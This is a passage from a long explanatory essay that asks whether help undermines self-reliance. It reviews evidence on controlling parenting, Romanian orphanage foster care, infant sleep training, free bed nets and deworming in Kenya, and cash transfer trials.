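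Supportive parents tend to be less controlling, so Bradshaw and colleagues also estimated each link while holding the other kind of parenting constant. The link between support and well-being fell only to 0.26, and the link between control and ill-being only to 0.20, but control was no longer significantly related to lower well-being. So parents who stop using guilt and threats but don't become more supportive may have children who are less anxious or depressed but no happier.

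An earlier meta-analysis of 36 studies covered more outcomes, including school achievement, motivation and children's sense of their own competence. All of them correlated with autonomy support, but the correlation was strongest for psychological health, at 0.38. Researchers have thus found more evidence linking autonomy support to children's psychological health than to their abilities.

Overparenting research is narrower and covers parents who do for their children what the children could do for themselves. Most of it concerns the "helicopter parents" of students and other young adults, and it generally finds small correlations between overparenting and anxiety or depression. There is less correlational evidence for young children like those Leonard studied. Bradshaw's team found too few studies of well-being in children under 12 to estimate the link for that age group.

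### Other explanations

These are correlations, and 76 per cent of the studies that Bradshaw's team combined took measurements at only one time. A depressed teenager may stop doing homework and getting up in the morning, and a worried mother may respond with pressure. That would produce a correlation between control and depression even if control did no harm.

Studies that follow families for years help somewhat with this. *Longitudinal Association between Maternal Autonomy Support and Controlling Parenting* cites one in which mothers' controlling behaviour consistently predicted their children's depressive symptoms between the ages of 13 and 17. In the meta-analysis, the main links did not differ significantly between longitudinal and other studies. But if some lasting feature of a family causes both the control and the depression, the two will go together whenever researchers measure them.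 A better test is whether a child's symptoms rise after the parents become more controlling than usual for them.

Genes could be such a feature. An anxious father may hover over his daughter and also pass on a tendency to be anxious, so she would be anxious even if he had never hovered. Adoptive families could help separate the effects of genes and hovering, since adoptive parents do not pass on their genes. Bradshaw's team checked whether the links varied with many things, including family income and the parents' education, but not with whether parent and child were genetically related.

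Another worry is who fills in the questionnaires. If an unhappy teenager rates both her own mood and her mother's parenting, her mood may affect both answers. In the meta-analysis, the link between psychological control and ill-being held when children, mothers or fathers described the parenting, but it was not significant when teachers or trained observers did. That is a serious problem for the claim that control causes the harm. But an observer sees a family for a short time while a child has years of experience, and parents rarely threaten to withdraw their love in front of a stranger. If the harm comes from feeling pressured, the child is also the only one who can report that feeling.

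Leonard's experiment avoids most of these difficulties. The researchers decided which children would have their puzzles solved, so neither the children's temperament nor their parents' genes can easily explain the result, and they measured it with a stopwatch. But the experiment covers only one adult, two puzzles and a couple of minutes with a box, while the correlational studies cover years of family life but cannot show what caused what. To combine the strengths of both, researchers could train a randomly chosen group of parents and compare how well their children and those of untrained parents manage alone some years later.

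### Whether autonomy matters everywhere

An old objection to self-determination theory is that autonomy is a Western preference rather than a human need. The psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama argued in 1991 that people in collectivist cultures put duty and deference to authority first, and so do not need autonomy the way Americans do. If they are right, advice to support a child's initiative might do little good in Seoul or Lagos.

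Supporters of the theory reply that autonomy does not mean independence. A son who follows his father's advice because he trusts him is acting autonomously, and so is a daughter who accepts family duties because she believes in them. On this view, the harm to children comes from pressure. Bradshaw's team tested whether the two main links varied with region, with how individualist a country is or with how much its culture stresses deference to authority. None of the three made a significant difference.

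That is fairly good evidence against the strong form of the objection, but the sample is uneven. About half of the studies came from North America, a quarter from Western Europe and a sixth from East Asia. Africa, South America and Oceania each had fewer than five studies of any of the links, too few for a separate estimate. The reply also separates autonomy from independence, which makes the theory easier to defend across cultures but less informative about self-reliance, since a child can be autonomous in this sense while depending on her parents for almost everything.

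### Why parents take over

Hana's father and the care assistants in Hunan take over partly because they are in a hurry. Leonard and Shachnai found that parents also take over because they undervalue what a child could learn from a task and underestimate what the child can already do. Parents are more likely to take over practical tasks, such as getting dressed, than academic ones, such as puzzles. This makes sense if they see puzzles as a chance to learn and getting dressed as something to finish before leaving the house.

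These beliefs can change. In experiments at children's museums, Leonard, Shachnai and their colleagues gave parents different cover stories about what a task was for and then watched them with their children. Parents took over less when they had been told that the child could learn something from the task. This remedy is simple, though it may work less well when parents are in a hurry.

How much the remedy matters depends on how takeovers affect children over the years. A child who gives up on a box after a minute may try another the next day, and most children eventually learn to close a jacket even if an adult did it for them at three. Leonard and Shachnai list the long-term effects of overparenting on children's persistence and achievement in science and mathematics among the questions they have yet to study.

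## Children left without care: orphanages and infant crying

Hana can learn to close her jacket if her father waits, because she has two working hands and he will help if she gets stuck. A baby alone in a cot can do far less for itself. If withholding help always built ability, babies who got very little attention would grow up unusually capable. Researchers could test this in Romania, where the state was raising tens of thousands of abandoned children in institutions.

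### The Bucharest trial

The institutions fed and housed the children, but each carer looked after many of them, and all the children ate, slept and used the toilet at the same times. Earlier studies had found that children taken in by families did better than those who stayed, but the families may have chosen the healthier ones. In 2001 the American researchers Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, in which they chose at random which children would go to families.

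Researchers screened 187 children from the city's six institutions for young abandoned children and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. The other 136 were between 6 and 31 months old. The researchers drew numbers from a hat to assign half of these children to foster families and half to care as usual, which at first meant staying in the institution. They also followed 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

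Bucharest had almost no foster care, so the team set up its own. It recruited 56 families and paid the foster parents a salary. Social workers visited weekly at first and less often later, and encouraged the parents to form a loving and lasting bond with the child. When the children were four and a half, the trial ended and the Romanian government took over support of the families.

| Age at test | Care as usual | Foster care | Never in an institution |
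|---|---|---|---|
| 3½ years | 77 | 86 | 103 |
| 4½ years | 73 | 81 | 109 |
| 18 years | 65 | 73 | 95 |

These are average scores on IQ tests or, at three and a half, on a similar test for infants. The tests changed as the children grew, so the table shows how far apart the groups were at each age, but not whether the children were gaining or losing ability.

The scores at 18 come from *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022). Sixteen years after the draw, the foster-care group was still nine points ahead. The researchers had scores for only 95 of the 136 children, so the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. Adjusting for the children's scores before the trial reduced the advantage to about seven points, which was only just statistically significant.

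This probably understates the benefit of leaving an institution. The researchers compared the children by their original group, wherever they lived later. Only 20 of the 68 children in the care-as-usual group were still in an institution at age four and a half, and all but 13 had moved to a family by 18. By then the trial was mainly comparing children who got a family early with children who got one later.

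The children in foster care did not catch up with those who had never lived in an institution. Some of the remaining gap may have arisen before the children entered the institutions, since they weighed nearly 600 grams less at birth on average than the comparison children.

### Attachment and everyday skills

The team designed its foster care to improve the relationship between child and carer rather than IQ, and some of the largest effects were on the children's relationships. Attachment is a young child's bond with the people she goes to for comfort and safety. Zeanah, Smyke and colleagues found serious disturbances of attachment among children aged 12 to 31 months in the institutions (*Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania*). Children who received better care had better-formed attachments, even after allowing for their cognitive level. Smyke, Zeanah and colleagues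 assessed the children in the trial at three and a half and found that foster care had improved their attachments (*Placement in Foster Care Enhances Quality of Attachment Among Young Institutionalized Children*, 2010).

*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combines about 7,000 measurements of the children up to the ages of 16 to 18. The foster-care group scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on IQ. It also had fewer signs of reactive attachment disorder (by 0.61 standard deviations), in which a child rarely turns to anyone for comfort when upset, and of disinhibited social engagement disorder (by 0.35), in which a child goes to a stranger as readily as to her own carer. Foster care had no clear overall effect on attention problems or on the pattern of electrical activity in the brain.

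The researchers also assessed independence more directly at 18, by measuring adaptive functioning, meaning how well people cope with the practical and social demands of daily life. According to PsyPost's *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*, the young people who had been assigned to foster care coped better. Years without a parent had left the others less able to look after themselves, though a child who never asks for comfort might look independent to a visitor.

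Humphreys and colleagues found that the quality of care observed in early childhood statistically accounted for 49 per cent of the gain in IQ, and the security of the child's attachment for 71 per cent, though the two shares overlap. Height, weight, head size, motor development and the response of the stress hormone cortisol did not account for a significant part. This suggests that the relationship with the caregiver caused the gain, though better food or schools may have contributed too.

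### Age at placement and later moves

In the early results, children who moved to a family sooner did better. At three and a half, those who had moved before 18 months old averaged 94, while those who had moved after 30 months averaged 80. Each extra month in the institution went with a score about 0.85 points lower. The researchers considered whether a sensitive period closed at about two, but thought it simpler to conclude that younger was better.

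The difference faded with time. By 16, age at placement had no significant effect on the combined cognitive, physical and brain measures. At 18, it was still weakly linked to IQ, on the edge of statistical significance. But every child in the foster-care group had moved by 33 months, so the trial cannot show what happens to children placed later.

By adolescence, whether a child had stayed with the same family mattered more. At the last assessment, 37 of 65 young people in the foster-care group had left their original foster family, and those who remained had better scores and fewer psychological symptoms. Those who stayed and those who left had been similar as infants, but foster parents may have given up on children who later became difficult. If the moves themselves caused the harm, losing help can hurt people who have come to rely on it, which could also happen when donors end aid abruptly.

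### Why deprivation did not teach independence

A three-year-old who gets no help with the wooden pyramid still has the blocks, and can learn something by pushing the wrong pegs into the wrong holes. The babies in the institutions had no equivalent material to learn from. Nelson's team describes the developing brain as needing an environment that infants can normally expect, including patterned light, speech and adults who respond. A baby who has never heard a language cannot supply the speech herself, and leaving her alone gives her no practice in doing so. Someone else has to talk to her until she has learned enough to talk.

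The warning that help undermines self-reliance depends on people being able to get what they need through their own efforts. An adult who stops receiving free meals may be able to find work, but a ten-month-old in an orphanage cannot get herself a parent.

Staff in the institutions did nearly everything for the children, but on a timetable. By Seligman and Maier's definition of control, a baby who gets her milk at noon whether or not she cries has no control over being fed. She gets a lot of help without learning that she can bring any of it about. The trial cannot separate the effect of this lack of control from the effect of too little talk, play and comfort, because foster care changed all of them at once.

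### Whether the trial was ethical

Many people object that researchers who suspected that institutions harmed children should not have left 68 of them there. The medical ethicist Joseph Fins made this case in 2014 in the Hastings Center's *Orphans to History*. A randomised trial is usually acceptable only if experts are uncertain which treatment is better, and Fins argued that experts already knew institutions were harmful. The researchers had admitted to having little confidence in institutional care for young children. As Douglas Wassenaar had pointed out in 2006, they also had no plan for moving the remaining children if foster care proved better.

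The researchers replied that a Romanian minister had invited them to do the study while officials were still debating whether foster care was better. Earlier studies were small, and none had assigned children at random. The Hastings Center also published their response to Fins, which lists the bodies that had examined the project, including four American university review boards and an ethics commission appointed by the Romanian government. Their best argument is that the trial took nothing away from the care-as-usual group, because hardly any foster care was available and the researchers left the authorities free to move any child to a family at any time.

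Fins would have preferred to put all 136 children in foster care and compare those who had left the institutions at different ages. That would have been kinder but would have produced less convincing evidence. In the actual trial, the differences by age at placement faded, while the difference between the randomised groups lasted. It is harder to say whether the country needed such strong evidence. Romania banned institutional care for most children under two in 2004, three years before the main results appeared in a journal, and Fins took this as a sign that the trial had been unnecessary. But the researchers had presented preliminary findings to ministries before publishing them, so the trial may still have influenced the law.

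### Does answering a cry teach a baby to cry?

In *Neurobiological limits and the somatic significance of love*, a study of Scottish parenting programmes, some parents and carers mentioned the Romanian orphans when they discussed whether to leave a baby to cry herself to sleep. Parents who go to the baby at once have the opposite worry, that they are teaching her to cry for attention instead of settling herself.

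Silvia Bell and Mary Ainsworth (1972) visited 26 mothers and their babies at home throughout the babies' first year. Babies whose mothers responded promptly to crying in the early months cried less by the end of the year and had more ways of communicating without crying. This suggests that answering a cry makes a baby less demanding.

The behaviourist Jacob Gewirtz disagreed. He thought a mother's attention rewards whatever her baby was doing just before it, so answering cries should produce more of them. In 1977 he and Elizabeth Boyd argued that Bell and Ainsworth's measures and statistics could not support their conclusion. A baby who cries often gives her mother more cries to ignore, so ignoring and crying can rise together even if ignoring does not cause crying. Gewirtz later found in an experiment that babies protested more when their mothers left if the mothers had responded to their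 protests, and less if the mothers had responded to other behaviour.

Hubbard and van IJzendoorn (1991) used home recordings of 50 Dutch families from the babies' first nine months. Contrary to Bell and Ainsworth's result, the more often mothers ignored crying in the first nine weeks, the less often the babies cried in the next nine weeks. This need not mean that neglect is good for babies, because mothers may have ignored mild fussing, which can settle by itself, while responding quickly to real distress.

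Bilgin and Wolke (2020) followed 178 British mothers and babies. *Infant sleep as a topic in healthcare guidance of parents*, a review, reports that they found no harm to attachment and no increase in crying at 18 months from leaving babies to cry in the first six months. Babies left to cry as newborns cried less often at three months. But only 8 to 13 per cent of parents (about 14 to 23 of the 178) said they often left their babies to cry, so the study could have missed a small or moderate effect. Bilgin and Wolke recommended neither leaving babies to cry nor always responding at once.

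### Trials of sleep training

In trials of sleep training, researchers choose at random which parents learn the technique, so the babies' temperament cannot easily explain the results. *Five-year follow-up of harms and benefits of behavioral infant sleep intervention* (Price, Wake and colleagues, 2012) reports on 326 Australian children whose parents had reported sleep problems at seven months. When the babies were eight to ten months old, nurses taught the parents of 173 of them one of two methods, while the other families had their usual care. In one method, controlled comforting, parents wait longer and longer before answering a cry (HealthDay, *Multiple Methods Can Safely Help Babies Get to Sleep, Study Shows*, 2012). In the other, camping out, a parent sits with the baby until she falls asleep and gradually withdraws over several weeks.

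At age six, the two groups did not differ significantly in mental health, sleep or attachment to their parents. An earlier follow-up found fewer symptoms of depression among the mothers who learned the methods. The findings at six are reassuring for parents who fear lasting harm, but they are not evidence that the training taught a lasting skill, since the trained children were not sleeping significantly better.

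Only 69 per cent of families took part in the trial's last follow-up, according to HealthDay's *No long term effects seen for letting infants cry before sleep*. Families in the usual-care group could have used the same techniques, and camping out involves little solitary crying. The trial therefore tested whether offering parents this help does harm, rather than whether leaving babies to cry does.

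Gradisar and colleagues (2016) ran a smaller Australian trial that tested crying more directly. They assigned 43 babies aged 6 to 16 months to graduated extinction (much the same as controlled comforting), a later bedtime, or a group whose parents only received information about sleep. Babies in both treatment groups fell asleep faster than the information group. A year later the three groups did not differ in attachment or behaviour, but with about 14 babies in each, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

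Gradisar's team also found no rise in the babies' cortisol. *Do responsive sleep interventions impact mental health in mother/infant dyads* objects that they measured it the next morning, long after the parent had left the room. Middlemiss and colleagues ran the one study that measured cortisol at the moment of separation. They found that it was high and stayed high even though the babies had stopped crying by the third night, so quiet babies may still be distressed. But that study had no comparison group, and a few nights of raised cortisol would not by themselves show lasting damage.

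It is also unclear what trained babies learn. In *A randomized controlled trial of an intervention for infants’ behavioral sleep problems*, the parents of 117 babies aged six to eight months attended a class on sleep and received support calls, while the parents of 118 others attended a class on infant safety. Six weeks later, motion sensors and diaries showed that about 97 per cent of the babies in both groups still woke at least twice a night. But 4 per cent of the trained parents described the sleep problem as severe, compared with 14 per cent of the others. The trained babies may have been going back to sleep without calling anyone, which would be a small gain in self-reliance, or their parents may have become less bothered by the waking.

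### Dose, age and the rest of the child's care

A baby who cries alone for half an hour every night for a week spends a total of three and a half hours without a response. The children in Bucharest had spent most of their lives in an institution, which for a 20-month-old comes to more than 14,000 hours. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events*, which draws on a long study of Romanian children adopted into British families, suggests that even institutional care does lasting damage only after some time. Children who had spent less than six months in institutions were largely unaffected, while those who had spent longer had markedly worse cognitive and mental health at every age. The children were not randomly assigned, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few bad nights cause permanent harm.

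Age may matter too. *The association between maternal-reported responses to infant crying* compares how mothers said they responded to crying with their children's depression at 18. Waiting to pick the baby up at four weeks was linked to later depression, but waiting at six months was not. Mothers may wait more with babies who are harder to soothe, and those babies may also be more prone to depression. The researchers doubted this explanation because it should have produced a link at six months as well. A single questionnaire is still weak evidence about an illness 18 years later. But the sleep trials also started at six months or later, when a baby may be able to find her thumb and has some means of settling herself, so their results do not cover newborns.

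The babies in these trials were also living with parents who fed, held and talked to them all day. Sleep training withheld one response for part of the night, and with camping out the parent stayed in the room, helping less but remaining attentive, as autonomy-supportive parents do. A parent outside the bedroom door can also go in if the crying sounds wrong, which a carer with a roomful of cots often cannot do. The children in Bucharest differed from the sleep-trained babies in all these ways, so comparing the two groups cannot show which difference matters most. No trial shows how the same training would affect a baby whom nobody answers during the day either.

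## Free bed nets and deworming pills

Adults can do far more for themselves than a baby can, so the warning that help undermines self-reliance should fit them better. Aid workers have long applied it to cheap goods that protect health, such as mosquito nets and deworming pills. In *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products*, the economist Pascaline Dupas (2012) quotes the Boston Globe's version of the conventional wisdom: "Give things away and they will be taken for granted." She also quotes One Acre Fund, a charity for farmers in East Africa, whose stated core value began "We don't give handouts".

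Ellerman grouped free nets with vaccination as a poor model for aid in general, because he believed that most aid has to change how people live and what they can do. But unlike a vaccine, a net requires continued effort from a family, who have to hang it, sleep under it every night and replace it after four or five years. If gifts discourage people from acting for themselves, we would expect families who get free nets to leave them in the packet and refuse to pay for another one later.

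### Nets in prenatal clinics

Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, tested the first of these predictions in Kenya. They randomly varied the price that prenatal clinics charged pregnant women for long-lasting insecticide-treated nets. Women who got a net free were no less likely to use it than women who paid.

The price stopped many women from getting a net. In a 2008 version of the paper, Cohen and Dupas estimated that uptake fell by 75 per cent when the price rose from nothing to $0.75, an eighth of the full price and the amount Kenyan clinics were then charging pregnant women.

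Cohen and Dupas found no sign among the women who paid that a price steers nets to the people who need them most, although supporters of charging say it does. They concluded that free distribution could save many more lives, probably at a lower cost per life, since a net also protects neighbours by killing mosquitoes. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, credits this experiment and others like it with helping to move policy towards lower fees for preventive health products.

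One reason for caution is that a woman who travels to a prenatal clinic has already made an effort for her health. The trip may therefore have screened out some of the people a price is supposed to screen out.

### A second net a year later

For Dupas's next experiment, in 2007, her team visited 1,120 households with children in Busia, a poor district of western Kenya where people catch malaria all year round. Each household got a voucher for the Olyset, a new and more comfortable kind of net, at a randomly chosen price, and had three months to use it at a local shop. Dupas (2014), the published version of the paper, reports how quickly demand fell as the price rose.

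| Price of the net | Share of households that bought it |
|---|---|
| Free | 97.5% |
| $0.60 | 70% |
| $1.40 | 55% |
| Just over $1.50 | About 30% |
| $3.80 | 7% |

The top price, $3.80, was about two days' wages for a farm labourer. Households that had paid more were no more likely to use their nets, and a year later about 90 per cent of those offered a free net were using one, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of those asked to pay the top price.

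Dupas then returned to four of the six areas and offered every household another Olyset for $2.30. The households had not known there would be a second offer. About 14 per cent of those that had faced a higher price the first time bought one. Among those that had paid $0.75 or less, the share was about seven percentage points higher. The difference is only borderline significant statistically, but the data rule out the low first price having reduced later purchases by more than a few points.

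The comparison also tends to understate any increase in demand caused by the cheap nets. Most households that had faced a low price already owned an Olyset and were deciding whether to buy a second, while most of the others were deciding whether to buy their first. A second net is usually worth less to a household, so even equal sales would have suggested that the cheap nets had made people more willing to buy.

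### Anchoring and learning

Two things could have affected what these households would pay. One is anchoring, in which people judge a price against earlier prices, so $2.30 seems high to someone who got the last net free. The other is learning by use. A family that sleeps under the net for a year finds out whether it is comfortable, whether it tears and whether the children get malaria less often. Nine in ten buyers said the Olyset was better than their earlier nets. The share who cited its effect on health as a reason rose from 26 per cent after two months to 40 per cent after a year.

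To measure the two forces separately, Dupas assumed that a household buys a net if the benefit it expects is greater than the price plus any sense of loss it feels because the price has gone up since last time. The expected benefit depends on how good the household thinks the net is, how much malaria is nearby and whether it already owns a net.

She estimated that a year's experience with a net raised households' opinion of it by 41 per cent. This increased demand as much as cutting the price from 150 shillings ($2.30) to 105 would have. Her estimate of the anchoring effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Taken at face value, anchoring would have made a second net feel about 16 shillings more expensive to a household that had got the first one free, about a third the size of the effect of learning.

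The size of the learning effect depends partly on the paper's assumption that a second net is worth 85 per cent as much as the first. If it is worth just as much, the effect is much smaller. The estimate of anchoring also changed between versions. The earlier draft found some anchoring at higher prices, though none around zero. The vouchers showed both the full price and the discount, so people could see that nets were not normally free. Anchoring might be stronger without that information, so donors who plan to end a subsidy have a reason to tell people the full price.

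Free nets might also teach people to wait for the next gift. Five months after the first vouchers, Dupas offered a water purifier at half price in the two areas where some households had received free nets. Those households bought the purifier about as often as the others, but only 256 households took part, so the test could have missed a modest drop.

Households surrounded by neighbours with cheap nets were less likely to buy one in the second year, although this result is statistically shaky. Dupas attributes this to there being less malaria around them. If so, they were less willing to pay because they needed a net less, and they were still just as able to look after themselves.

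The free nets did not spoil the market for nets, which hardly existed. None of the 23 local shops that Dupas approached would stock the Olyset net at a wholesale price above $1.50, because the owners feared that nobody would buy it. A later study, *Demand and willingness-to-pay for bed nets in Tanzania* (Gingrich, Ricotta and colleagues, 2017), found something similar in Tanzania, where the government had also run free campaigns. It let people buy nets with their own money, and many did. But a Ghanaian study, *Willingness-to-pay for long-lasting insecticide-treated bed nets*, found that people would pay only between $0.50 and $1.40. After receiving free nets, people still seem willing to pay something but too poor or too unconvinced to pay the full cost.

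### Products that people like less after trying them

Trying the Olyset net made people more willing to buy one later because it was better than they expected. Water disinfectant makes a worse impression, at least at first. Families taste the chlorine on the first day, but a bottle lasts only about a month, which is too short to see whether the children have less diarrhoea. In one Kenyan study that Dupas describes, mothers who received a single free bottle were no more likely than others to be using disinfectant two years later. Repeated free supplies seemed to raise later use.

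The best evidence for charging also comes from water disinfectant. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro found in Zambia that raising the price from 300 to 800 kwacha, both very small sums, cut the share of households that bought it from 80 to 50 per cent. But the share that put it in their water stayed at about 30 per cent. The higher price mostly put off households that would not have used the disinfectant anyway. So the conventional wisdom is right about some products, and a donor can find out which by checking whether people use what they were given.

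### Why nobody took over the deworming programme

Intestinal worms infected more than 90 per cent of pupils in the Busia schools where ICS Africa, a Dutch charity, began handing out deworming pills in 1998. The pills kill the worms, but children soon catch more from contaminated soil and water, so they need treatment twice a year. The programme had no natural end, and the charity wanted the community to pay part of the cost. *The Illusion of Sustainability* (Kremer and Miguel, 2007) reports the results of that attempt.

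In 2001, after two or three years of free deworming pills, 25 of 50 schools, chosen at random, began to charge. Parents paid a single fee per family, which came to about $0.30 per child, a fifth of what the treatment cost. In the schools where pills stayed free, 75 per cent of households had a child treated, compared with 19 per cent in the schools that charged. Parents with several children paid less for each but dropped out just as often, so having to pay at all mattered more than the amount. Parents of sicker pupils were no more likely to pay.

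The charity also had teachers and visiting lecturers teach pupils to wash their hands, wear shoes and stay out of infected water, at a cost of at least $0.44 per pupil per year. A year later, 24 per cent of these pupils wore shoes, compared with 26 per cent in schools without the lessons, and their hands and uniforms were no cleaner.

Asking for a commitment did not work either. Researchers asked some pupils whether they would come to school on treatment day and whether they wanted the pills. Of those pupils, 98 per cent said yes to both, but they were no more likely to take the pills than pupils who had not been asked. J-PAL reports a similar result from Dupas's experiment with nets, where 92 per cent of the people asked agreed to buy one, but those asked were no more likely to buy a net than anyone else.

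One possible explanation is that free treatment had made parents feel entitled to the pills. Kremer and Miguel could not test this properly. Families with three years of free treatment dropped out no more than families with two, but one year is a small difference, and no school had charged from the beginning. They had better evidence for another explanation, that parents had heard from friends that the worms come back. For each additional friend a parent had with a child in a school that got the pills early, the parent's own child was about three percentage points less likely to take them, and the parent was more likely to call the pills "not effective".

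Dupas thinks more than 19 per cent of parents might have paid for deworming pills if the pills had never been free. In her view, the years of free pills made parents less willing to pay because they learned that a pill does little for the child who swallows it.

### A pill that mostly helps other people

Kremer and Miguel had earlier estimated that three-quarters of the benefit of deworming goes to people other than the treated child, because a child without worms does not pass worm eggs into the soil where others play. This is why voluntary payment for deworming fails.

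Suppose a village has 100 families with one child each, and a deworming pill costs $1.50 per child and does $4 worth of good. The child's own family gets $1 of this, and the other $3 is spread over the rest of the village. If every family pays, each gets $1 from its own pill and $3 from everyone else's, so it is $2.50 better off. But a family that stops paying saves $1.50 and loses only $1, which leaves it 50 cents ahead. The same is true of every other family, so they all stop paying and the worms return.

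A subsidy may not solve this. Deworming pills can cause stomach ache and vomiting, and parents had to go to the school to sign a form. If a family counts this trouble as 80 cents, a free pill leaves it 20 cents ahead, but a 30-cent fee leaves it 10 cents behind. It then refuses a pill that would have done $3 worth of good for its neighbours. Health lessons won't change its mind, because the family has not made a mistake.

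The fee also saved little money. By Kremer and Miguel's cost figures, $10,000 of public money would treat about 6,770 children without a fee or about 7,280 with one. Parents would have to contribute nearly $2,200 in total, or $4.26 for each of the roughly 500 extra children, while treating a child without a fee costs $1.48.

### Twenty years later

Deworming might still make people more self-reliant in another way, by leaving them healthier and better schooled. Joan Hamory, Miguel, Kremer and colleagues followed the Busia pupils for up to 20 years. In *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (2021), they reported that pupils who had received two to three extra years of treatment earned 13 per cent more per hour as adults, and spent 14 per cent more, than those whose schools had started later. If that is right, free deworming made the children better able to support themselves, even though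 their parents never took over providing the pills.

Other researchers doubt that a few years of cheap pills could do so much. A 2015 Cochrane review pooled the trials of mass deworming and concluded that it does not improve children's average weight, haemoglobin or school performance. The same year, epidemiologists reanalysed the Busia data and found mistakes in the original work, including a coding error that had exaggerated the benefits to schools several kilometres away. Miguel and Kremer accepted the error but maintained that treatment had reduced infection among untreated children nearby. They and their supporters also argue that many of the pooled trials were too small or too short to detect important gains.

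The earnings result comes from one project in a district with unusually heavy infection, and its margin of error is wide, so the gain may be much smaller elsewhere. The dispute matters less for who should pay, because even if only half the benefit goes to others, rather than three-quarters, many families will still treat fewer children than their neighbours would like.

### Whose self-reliance

Giving families their first bed net for free did not stop them from buying nets themselves. With deworming, a family may act in its own interest by declining to pay, but the worms then spread to others. Household self-reliance was therefore the wrong goal for deworming, just as it would be for road repair.

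The village in the example could still be self-reliant collectively. If it taxed every family $1.50 and bought the pills, each family would be $2.50 better off and nobody could drop out. Kremer and Miguel point out that projects meant to become self-sustaining usually rely on volunteers and do not give communities the power to make people pay. In the same part of Kenya, donors who had been maintaining wells trained local committees to take over, and ten years later 43 per cent of the boreholes were useless. Kremer and Miguel conclude that there may be no alternative to permanent subsidies, paid for by domestic taxpayers or foreign donors.

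That choice raises Ellerman's worry again at the level of government. A parent who leaves deworming to the school loses nothing, but a health ministry that could afford the pills and leaves them to a foreign charity may never learn to buy and deliver them itself. The experiments in Busia followed households, so they cannot show whether free pills have this effect on a ministry.

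## Cash transfers and time-limited programmes for the poorest

Cash can replace wages, while a free net replaces only one purchase, so cash gives people a more general reason to stop providing for themselves. If poor families work less when they receive it, Ellerman's worry about undercutting self-reliance applies more strongly to cash than to nets. Some aid agencies think they can avoid this problem by giving a family a lot of help at once and then leaving permanently.

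### Money and work

Economic theory does not settle whether cash transfers make people work more or less. People may take more free time because they have more money, or turn down work because they could lose the benefit, a loss that acts like a tax on wages. But they may work more if the money pays for a sewing machine, a bus fare to a city with jobs, or enough food to get through a day's labour.

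*Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed seven randomised trials of government cash programmes in Honduras, Indonesia, Morocco, Mexico (two trials), Nicaragua and the Philippines. The payments were worth between 4 and 20 per cent of what a household consumed, and most came with conditions such as keeping children in school. The pooled estimate was that a programme of average size would reduce the share of adults in work by 0.4 percentage points, from 56 per cent, and the average working week by five minutes, from 21 hours. Men worked about half an hour more a week and women about half an hour less, though the estimate for women is very uncertain. The estimated chance that a new programme would cut employment by more than 2.3 points was about 5 per cent.

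These programmes gave people little reason to work less, because the payments were too small to live on and people rarely lost them by earning more. Governments that lack records of people's incomes tend to choose recipients by where they live, how many children they have or what they own, and pay them the same amount for years. In one of the Mexican programmes, a family that consumed 100 pesos more could expect to lose about 15 pesos in future payments. In Indonesia the expected loss was 4 per cent of the extra consumption. A benefit that shrinks with every extra day's wages might discourage work more.

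*Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2026) combined trials in low- and middle-income countries and found that cash without conditions raised both work and income on average, with no evidence that it demotivates people.

### The same money, paid three ways

The largest trial of a basic income is in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly sends money to people's phones. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, randomly divided 295 villages into four groups. (Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.)

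| Group | Villages | Payment to each adult |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve-year | 44 | $0.75 a day, paid monthly for 12 years |
| Two-year | 80 | $0.75 a day, paid monthly for 2 years |
| Lump sum | 71 | About $500, in two instalments two months apart |
| Comparison | 100 | Nothing |

The main published results come from surveys between October 2019 and January 2020, when the two-year payments were about to end. By then adults in all three paid groups had received roughly the same amount, but only the twelve-year group expected to receive much more.

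None of the three groups worked less overall. In the twelve-year villages people did less paid farm work and spent more time working for themselves. These villages had a quarter more non-farm businesses than the comparison villages, and businesses' takings minus costs were more than 50 per cent higher. According to OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023), the lump-sum villages did best, opening more businesses and earning more from them than the twelve-year group. But the gap between the two was not statistically significant. The evidence is clearer that the two-year group gained less than the lump-sum group.

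The researchers attribute this to the minimum sum needed to start a business. Suppose a stall costs $500 and a couple receive about $45 a month between them. If they save half, they can open the stall after about 22 months. In the two-year group, only two months of payments would then remain to stock it, so starting may not seem worthwhile. A couple in the twelve-year group would have another ten years of payments to invest, and a couple in the lump-sum group could have opened the stall in the first few months. People in the twelve-year group were also far more likely to turn their monthly payments into lump sums by joining savings clubs, whose members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the pot.

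Mental health improved in all three groups but least among the families who received the lump sum, perhaps because they had put their money at risk and knew that no more was coming.

The lump-sum group provides the best test of self-reliance so far. After almost two years without a payment, it was still running more businesses than the comparison villages. Researchers cannot test the twelve-year group in this way until its payments end in about 2030.

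### A thousand dollars a month in the United States

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result from two US states. The researchers randomly chose 1,000 people on low incomes to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Excluding the payments, the incomes of those on $1,000 were about $2,000 a year lower than those of the others. They received $11,400 a year more from the trial, so their own income was about 18 cents lower for each extra dollar.

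That is a modest fall, and most of the money still added to recipients' income. But Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that people used the time for other productive activities, and no significant rise in the number of degrees they completed. Recipients reported greater well-being only in the first year.

Payment size cannot fully explain the difference from Kenya, since the Kenyan payments were large enough to cover basic needs. A more likely reason is what the money could buy. A Kenyan farm labourer who gets $500 can stock a shop and earn more for her time than she did as a labourer. An American shop assistant who gets $1,000 can more easily afford to work less, but her hourly wage stays the same. The recipients' circumstances may matter too. The US government's Administration for Children and Families (ACF), which rates the trial's design as high quality, notes that 57 per cent of participants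 were parents and 32 per cent had a disability, so some may have had good reasons to want fewer hours.

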